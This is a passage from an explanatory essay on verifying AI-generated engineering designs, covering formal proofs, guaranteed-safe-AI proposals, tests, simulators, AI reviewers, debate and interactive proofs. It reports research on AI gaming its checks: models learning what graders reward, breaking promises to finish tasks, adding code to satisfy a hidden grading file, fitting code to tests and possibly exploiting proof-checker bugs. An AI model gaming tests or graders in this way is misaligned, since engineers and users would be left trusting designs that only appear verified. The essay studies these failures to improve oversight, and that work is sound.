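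The kernel can also be wrong. In August 2026, AI agents helped expose bugs in Lean's kernel. An honest author is unlikely to hit such a bug by accident, but an AI system that has learned to get proofs accepted by any means might search for one. Rechecking the proof with Lean's other kernels helps unless they share the bug. It doesn't protect against a script that reports success when the checker has crashed, or against someone installing a different version of the program from the one the proof covers.

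### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs from software to whatever an AI system does in the physical world. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro published *Provably Safe Systems*, which argues that people can control very capable AI only by building systems that provably meet human requirements. They expected AI to find the proofs. One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order and provably cannot make certain pathogens.

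David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, developed a more detailed framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states what must not happen in that model;
- a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the AI system meets the specification in the model.

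The guarantee can limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. For the pressure vessel, the specification might be that the chance of the pressure exceeding 12 bar in any year is below one in 1,000. An AI system could propose any controller, but the plant would use only one that the verifier had passed.

Suppose the proof shows that the vessel stays within its rating unless one of three things happens in a year: the reaction exceeds 7.5 bar per second (at most a 1 in 50,000 chance), two sensors fail together (1 in 20,000), or the valve sticks (1 in 1,000). The chance that at least one happens is no more than the sum of the three, about 0.107%, so this vessel narrowly fails. The valve accounts for more than 90% of that total, so adding a second valve would help far more than any improvement to the program.

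Engineers can combine these three figures in a proof, but they have to estimate the figures themselves from tests and experience, so the limits on measuring very rare failures still apply.

### Objections about the physical world

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. His example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check that bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but nobody had a proof that the lander would reach the surface safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Removing the software risk completely would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

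Dickson also thinks the most serious dangers are too complicated to model. He argues that scientists would have to simulate a whole human body for years to predict exactly what a new virus would do to someone. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Scientists would also need detailed data about the body's starting condition, which they can't yet collect.

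Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 framework, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. The limit of 7.5 bar per second, for example, covers every slower reaction, so engineers don't need to predict what any of them will do. For viruses, she suggests checking only whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone, so the check doesn't require simulating a human body.

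This answers Dickson's claim that a guarantee needs an exact model, but caution can rule out useful designs. Ammann accepts that her virus test would also block some helpful gene therapies. An engineer who was unsure about the reaction might assume that pressure rises at 20 bar per second. The controller would then have to open the valve at 4 bar to keep the peak at 12 bar, and the plant might be unable to operate below 4 bar.

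Some critics doubt that even the simplified biology is achievable. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says such proposals need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

Dickson unfairly presents the 2024 framework as a promise of zero failures. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the UK programme that funds this research, replies that its specifications can include probabilities. Ammann also proposes a monitor that compares the world with the model while the system runs and switches to a simpler backup if the two diverge. With three pressure sensors, a monitor could raise an alarm as soon as one disagreed with the others. Monitoring is useful because the guarantee depends on assumptions that may stop holding, though one commenter on her reply objected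 that nobody with a real guarantee would need a monitor.

Dickson makes a stronger point when he asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. Ammann suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system. This could work well for a program, because a computer can check that it has received exactly the right file, but for a pressure vessel someone still has to inspect the welds.

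Dickson and Ammann also disagree about how soon AI will help. Dickson expected it to make proofs easier to find, but not to solve the harder problem of modelling the world in time to matter. Ammann expected AI assistants to help people write models and find mistakes in them. AI has since made proofs far easier to produce, as both expected, but its largest successes so far are in software and digital circuits, and Dickson never doubted that people could verify those.

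Ammann limits the proposal to fields that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and doesn't recommend it for chatbots. Much of the disagreement is then about how many important dangers fall within those fields.

### What ARIA's programme has changed

ARIA, a British government research agency, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop and test these ideas. Dalrymple designed the programme and ran it at first. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

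The programme has changed since then. In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it would no longer fund a team to develop specialised AI for this work, because Dalrymple expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in the updated plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme ends in 2027.

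ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight new projects, with £22 million in total, that will test whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, including code on millions of Android devices. In an earlier project on the supply of medicines, researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, modelled supply chains mathematically, and identified promising uses. None of these projects has produced a physical system that runs under a proved guarantee.

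ARIA says it made the change because AI is progressing quickly and better security is urgently needed. It does not cite any failure to model the physical world. The programme has nonetheless moved towards the kind of system for which critics already accepted that proof works. Physical systems remain a later goal, so the harder part of the 2024 proposal is still largely untested.

### Whether long proofs force people to trust the AI

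In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) doubt that formal proof can solve the problem of checking AI systems that people no longer understand. They argue that if a proof is short enough to inspect, people could have checked the argument informally, and if it is too long, people have to trust the AI system that wrote it.

The first claim is doubtful. Kempe's proof about map colouring was short enough to inspect, but mathematicians took eleven years to find the mistake. The second claim is wrong because the kernel can check a proof of any length, whoever wrote it.

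Marro and colleagues also warn that a specification may be wrong, and a version of their argument holds for long specifications. The proof for Signal's encryption code depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. If an AI system wrote lines like these and nobody examined them, users would be relying on the system's definition of "secure", no matter how many kernels had checked the proof.

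Marro and colleagues propose a remedy for mathematics that could help here. AI critics point to specific errors, so judges never have to assess a whole answer. In their experiment, critics disputed about 620 answers, and people had to rule on only 44 because AI judges agreed on the rest. A critic could similarly show that the sorting specification allows an empty list as the output for [3, 1, 2], which anyone can see is wrong. But examples drawn from a model of the world can't reveal a hazard that the model leaves out.

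### What people still have to understand

Even with a complete proof, the engineer approving the valve controller needs to know what the requirements leave open, such as when the valve shuts again. She also needs to know which assumptions connect the program to the vessel, how likely each is to fail, and what would happen if it did. Finally, she needs to know what the proof covers, since a proof about the source code doesn't automatically apply to the machine code in the controller. In the plan for ARIA, Ammann similarly concludes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine those carefully.

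Reading the specification instead of the program saves a lot of work only if the specification is easier to understand. For sorting it usually is, because it only requires the output to be in the correct order and contain the same values as the input. These requirements apply equally to simple and highly optimised programs, so people who have examined them don't have to re-examine them when someone rewrites the program.

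Larger systems can need long specifications. The original high-level specification of seL4, an operating-system core, had about 4,900 lines, and the C code it described had 8,700. The specification was more abstract than the code, but still too long to understand quickly.

For the valve controller, a complete specification is hardly shorter than the program. To close the gap in the two requirements, the engineer could add that the valve must shut whenever the reading is above 0 and below 8 bar. If she also requires the controller to repeat its last command between 8 and 9 bar, she has restated all four of the program's rules. A proof that the program follows them could still catch a typing error, but reading the specification would take as much thought as reading the program.

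Some designs have no clear specification. Nobody can write down precisely which camera images show a pedestrian, so a car maker can't prove that its software recognises every pedestrian.

An engineer can, however, specify only the few properties whose failure would be most dangerous and ask for a proof of those. The specification "If the reading is 9 bar or more, command the valve open" is the same length whether the program has 300 lines or 300,000. She would still need other checks for the rest of the program's behaviour and for the accuracy of the reading.

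## Tests, simulation and AI reviewers

Most AI-generated designs will reach engineers without a complete proof, and a proof of one property doesn't cover the rest of the design. Engineers can check what hasn't been proved with tests, simulations and AI reviewers, all of which are usually faster than reading the design. But if the AI generating the designs can tell what a check rewards, it may learn to pass the check without producing a good design.

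### Designs that fit their tests

Suppose engineers test an AI-written valve controller at 8.5, 9.0 and 9.5 bar. A program that opens the valve only when the reading is exactly 9.0 or 9.5 passes all three tests but keeps the valve shut at 9.3. A competent programmer wouldn't write this by accident, but an AI agent that keeps changing its code until the tests pass could end up with something similar.

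Engineers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests run. Zheng and colleagues point out that no single coverage figure can show that verification is complete. For example, the tests at 8.5 and 9.5 bar run every line of the controller's program, so their coverage is 100%, but they miss its typing error.

Tests are harder for an agent to tailor its code to if it hasn't seen them, which is why StrongDM often stores its scenarios away from its agents' code. If the sensor covers 0 to 12 bar, the program that opens only at 9.0 and 9.5 is wrong for almost a quarter of the range. Ten new readings chosen at random would have about a 94% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.75^10). Random tests are much less likely to find a fault that affects one input in a billion.

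Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a large experiment in letting tests guide AI agents without human supervision. In early 2026, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 Claude agents to work on a C compiler. They wrote about 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor, as well as the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL and the game Doom. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

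To start Linux on an ordinary PC, the compiler still relies on GCC, an established compiler, for one small part, because its own version takes up over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. The code it produces is less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Near the end of the project, new features often broke existing ones.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' environment. He warns that the check must be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem. When the agents tried to compile Linux, they all got stuck on the same bug, so he had GCC compile most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If Linux failed to run, the agents could look for the fault in the files the new compiler had handled. This worked because a reliable compiler already existed for comparison. Engineers won't have such a reference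 for a new kind of design.

De Moura argues that the compiler is fitted to its tests, because it contains fixed values that satisfy the test suite, and that it won't work in general. He thinks this would probably be caught by property-based testing, in which an engineer states a rule, such as "any reading of 9 bar or more opens the valve", and software checks the rule on many generated inputs. But he adds that a sufficiently adversarial designer can adapt to any fixed method of testing. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

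A compiler that builds SQLite must do much more than reproduce stored answers, so de Moura's criticism goes too far if he means it to apply to the whole program. But the agents used SQLite and similar projects as targets, so success on those projects is weak evidence that the compiler can handle unfamiliar code. Carlini says the compiler builds many projects but not all, and that he is uneasy about programmers deploying software they have never personally verified.

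### Learning to please the grader

AI developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader rewards good results. The model may learn to do what people want, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what people want, so test scores can't distinguish them.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, then made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies were then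 given a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

An early version of the model broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of what the model had learned about the grader therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the training run.

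A broader set of 14 coding tests showed the same trend on average, although its strength varied. As training went on, the model increasingly chose the coding style it believed the grader preferred over the one users or developers preferred. When the documents described a conflict between users' and developers' preferences instead, its behaviour changed comparatively little. In one transcript, a model added irrelevant code because a hidden grading file checked for it.

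Because these versions had no safety training, released models may behave better. But the experiment gives engineers a reason to be cautious about relying on passed tests. A model with this tendency might write an excellent valve controller if it predicts that the grader will check the right things, but write a careless routine for handling a broken wire if it predicts that nobody will check that routine.

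### Checking a simulation against measurements

Engineers who rely on a simulator need to know whether it solves its equations accurately and whether those equations describe the real object. In 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord during a test before delivery. The engineers' computer model had divided parts of the structure too coarsely and underestimated the shear forces in some walls by 47%. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted that the base would fail at a depth of 62 metres; it had failed at 65. To catch such errors, engineers commonly repeat a calculation with finer divisions and see whether the answer changes.

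To find out whether the equations fit the world, engineers compare predictions with measurements. In 2009 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a standard method for simulations of heat and fluid flow. Suppose a simulator predicts that pressure in a test vessel will peak at 10.8 bar, and the engineers measure 11.3. The prediction is 0.5 bar too low, but some of the gap may have other causes. The calculation has a typical numerical error of 0.05 bar, uncertain inputs such as the gas temperature contribute 0.1, and the pressure gauge another 0.1. If these errors are independent, they combine to

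√(0.05² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.15 bar.

Doubling this gives a margin of 0.3 bar at roughly 95% confidence. The model itself therefore probably predicts a peak between 0.2 and 0.8 bar too low. If it predicts 11.4 bar for the real vessel, the true peak could be 12.2 bar, above the vessel's rating of 12 bar.

The comparison applies only to similar conditions. A test with a mild reaction is poor evidence about a runaway one, because a runaway reaction can make the liquid foam, and a valve vents foam more slowly than gas. Engineers also often adjust a simulator until it matches their measurements. They then need a new measurement to test it, since agreement with the old ones no longer proves much.

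An AI designer can exploit a simulator's errors unintentionally. Suppose it proposes 1,000 designs that all have a true peak pressure of 12.3 bar, and the simulator's error varies randomly from design to design, with a typical size of 0.3 bar. The lowest of the 1,000 predictions will be about 1 bar too low on average, so the winning design will seem to peak at about 11.3 bar. This error grows as the AI tries more designs. Engineers should therefore physically test the chosen design, even if the simulator has predicted others accurately.

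### Plant designs that software can check

A process plant is too large to test as a whole before anyone builds it, but software can check its plans. Schweidtmann and Demeyer propose four layers of checks:

- syntactic checks, which confirm that each file has the right format;
- semantic checks, which confirm that the documents agree, for example that a valve in the piping diagram is also in the instrument list and the 3D model;
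- physical checks, which cover the balance of mass and energy, the flow through pipes and the limits of the equipment;
- safety checks, which cover relief cases, hazardous areas and the distances between units.

If a check finds a pipe crossing a walkway, the AI agent moves the pipe and the check runs again. The new route changes the pressure lost along the pipe, which may require a different pump, so one small correction can affect several other checks. Schweidtmann and Demeyer want every proposed change to come with a list of which checks ran and which did not. They also warn that a mistake in a shared check could spread to many designs at once.

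Song (2026) argues in *Engineering as Code* that today's design files make such checks needlessly hard because they record shapes but not what the designers intended. If a pipe passes through a wall modelled without an opening, the software reports a collision, even if the engineers meant the pipe to go there. Designers see so many of these false alarms that they learn to ignore them. Song proposes a text language in which designers state what each part is, how it connects to others and where it goes. Software can then check these statements while the designer is still working.

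Song's prototype checked a rack of telecommunications equipment against 64 rules, such as one requiring a sufficient power supply, in less than 200 milliseconds. It caught every violation Song planted. This shows that the software applies its rules correctly, but not how many real mistakes the rules don't cover.

Checks this fast could also serve as rewards for training AI designers, which is one of Song's aims. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained this way might learn to satisfy 64 rules instead of learning to design good racks.

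### How many faults AI reviewers catch

AI reviewers can look for problems that nobody has written a rule for. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later recheck. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests. In the table, the few unreadable verdicts count as rejections.

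| Reviewer and effort setting | Wrong changes rejected | Correct changes rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 33% | 6% | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5, high | 55% | 6% | 12 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 35% | 6% | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 51% | 9% | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 22% | 6% | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 49% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

Haiku at medium effort had the highest false-alarm rate, at 20%. At low effort, Opus approved 18 changes without any recorded reasoning, and six of them were wrong.

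The true detection rates may be higher, because some of the reviewers' apparent mistakes may have been reasonable. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, an AI judge decided that the original request might not require what the failed test checked. Two of the researchers work for a company that makes an AI review tool, so they have no obvious reason to understate how well AI reviewers perform.

When faults are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most rejections false alarms. Opus at high effort rejected two of 35 correct changes, or about 6%. At that rate, if 10 of 1,000 changes were wrong, it would reject about five of the wrong changes and 57 of the correct ones, so more than 90% of its rejections would be false alarms. The exact figure is uncertain because the sample is small. Engineers who receive this many false alarms may stop reading its rejections carefully.

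AI reviewers also miss most faults in other benchmarks. The best systems in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) caught about a third of known defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, caught only 8.1% of the defects, although 78% of its comments were useful. A company that asked its programmers whether they liked the comments would overrate this tool. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), existing review tools also missed many defects when the evidence emerged over several rounds of discussion and revision.

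These rates are not clearly worse than those of people, who found about a third of the planted faults in some experiments, though the tasks were too different for a close comparison. A review that costs cents can still be worthwhile, as long as nobody uses its approval as a reason to skip a check that catches more faults.

### When checkers miss the same faults

If one AI reviewer misses too much, a company can add another. The share of faults that both miss is

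(share the first misses) × (share of those that the second also misses).

Suppose each reviewer alone would miss 10% of faulty designs. Out of 1,000 faulty designs, the first reviewer misses 100. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the second catches 90 of those, and 10 (1%) get past both. If their mistakes are correlated, so that the second misses 70% of what the first missed, it catches only 30, and 70 (7%) get past both. Even if each further reviewer also missed only 70% of what was left, it would take eight reviewers in total to get below 1%.

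Engineers once hoped to avoid this problem by having separate teams write the same program. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in an experiment published in 1986. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities separately wrote software to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the researchers ran each version on a million random inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

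*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed an initial screening. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake. They had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and they calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. If the points lie almost in a straight line, for example, the circle through them is enormous, but a circle about as wide as the distance between the two outermost points would contain them. Programs from different agents, in different languages, often failed on the same inputs.

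Diversity still helped when Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer. Average failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting corrected mistakes that only one program made, but not those shared by two of the three.

Language models share mistakes on other tasks too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, so better reviewers may also be less independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3%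 of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

These percentages describe which mistake two models make when both are wrong, unlike the 70% in the example, which describes how often both are wrong. Forecasting data measure shared error more directly. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three leading models across 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. The two models that Anand compared shared far fewer errors, so the extent to which models share errors depends heavily on the task and the models.

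In code and document review, adding a different model can help find more errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, one review by the model that had written the material and one by a different model together found 56.7% of planted errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer.

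AI reviewers can also agree on a false alarm. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how more than 80 AI agents, including some told to attack the claim, all endorsed a report of a security flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that didn't exist. A single practical test refuted it. The result of running a program doesn't depend on what the agents believe about the code, so a test may add more than another AI reviewer would.

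### Helping a weak judge check a stronger system

People will increasingly have to judge designs made by AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose, since a single counterexample can refute it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a form of debate in which one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem and another agrees or disagrees with it. Compared with letting the proposer argue alone, adding the critic made the weaker AI judge more accurate in three of five model pairings, mainly by helping it recognise wrong solutions, and made no clear difference in the other two.

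Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This explanation is tentative because it is based on only five pairings. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit with less work.

Other results are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges, while hearing one expert argue for one answer did not. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a method in which two AI systems work through their disagreement together. It worked better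 than debate for the weakest judges, by 6.3% on average, and slightly worse for stronger ones.

Developers can also train a model to make its work easier to check. In prover-verifier training, a strong model, the prover, is rewarded for correct solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, accepts. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems in 2024. They also trained the prover to write convincing wrong solutions, so that the verifier would learn to reject them. People with little time then judged the helpful solutions more accurately, but the prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as with training for correctness alone. In other research, training a model only to win human approval made people's judgments less accurate.

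In an interactive proof, an idea from theoretical computer science, a checker tests a stronger system's claim by asking questions that the system can't predict. Each question has a known chance of exposing a false claim, so the method can give a guarantee even if the system is trying to deceive the checker. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a person could use this method to check an AI system's claim without seeing how the system works inside.

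Suppose an AI system claims that C is the product of two matrices, A and B, which are tables of numbers with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying them in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. Instead, the checker chooses a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr.

This takes about three million steps. If C has a wrong number in some column, changing that column's entry in r from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides. The two sides can therefore be equal for at most one of those two values, so each test catches a wrong C with probability at least one half. After 20 tests, the chance of accepting a wrong C is below one in a million, however clever the system is.

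This works because one wrong number affects half of all possible tests. Many claims lack that property. Zhang and colleagues also consider a conference schedule that must meet a list of requirements, such as no speaker having two sessions at once. If a schedule breaks one requirement out of 100, a random check has only a 1% chance of finding it. The organiser would need 299 random checks to reduce the chance of accepting the schedule to 5%, about three times the work of checking all 100 requirements once.

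People also make mistakes when checking. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to get through, but it also gives the person another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. Using assumed human error rates, Zhang and colleagues calculate that five short checks of a matrix product would accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. Doing the full multiplication once by hand would accept a wrong product at most 6.2% of the time and a correct one at least 94% of the time. The study had no human participants, so the real error rates are unknown.

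The guarantee also requires a claim that is definitely true or false and a test fixed in advance. An engineer could rely on the guarantee to check a large calculation behind a plant design, but not to establish that the plant is safe, because nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong.

### Invalid certificates in a route planner

Even a careful set of checks can fail, as happened with KAYROS, a program for planning delivery routes when travel times vary during the day. Its lead developer built it with extensive help from AI tools. For some problems, it issues a certificate that no better set of routes exists. Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues (2026) report in *KAYROS* that they twice found published certificates to be wrong.

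On the first occasion, the affected problems had travel times that jump at certain moments. The program replaced each jump with a very steep slope, which interacted badly with rounding in its calculations. A separate search program, which looks for good routes without trying to prove them optimal, then found better routes than 43 of the supposedly optimal ones. The team withdrew all 160 certificates for that group of problems.

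The team's procedure now requires four runs, with two starting points and two configurations, to reach the same result. On the second occasion, all four reached the same wrong answer. When a partial route had several possible durations, the program considered only one of them instead of the shortest, so it discarded a route that would have improved the solution. All four runs had this fault, and it was exposed when two configurations of the separate search program found a better solution.

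An independent checker had correctly recalculated the cost of the routes throughout, but it couldn't check whether better routes existed. The certificates don't include evidence for that, like the multipliers that prove a mix of relief valves is the cheapest. Rascoussier and colleagues list independently verified bounds of that kind as future work.

After the second repair, the team ran the whole procedure again. Of the 468 earlier certificates, 466 had the same values, and the team withdrew the other two. By August 2026 the public collection contained 704 certificates, and the search for better solutions continues after each one is published. Someone who finds a mistake in a delivery-route certificate after release can correct the record, but engineers would have to run the competing search for a relief valve before installing it, because otherwise a burst vessel might be the first evidence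 of a mistake.
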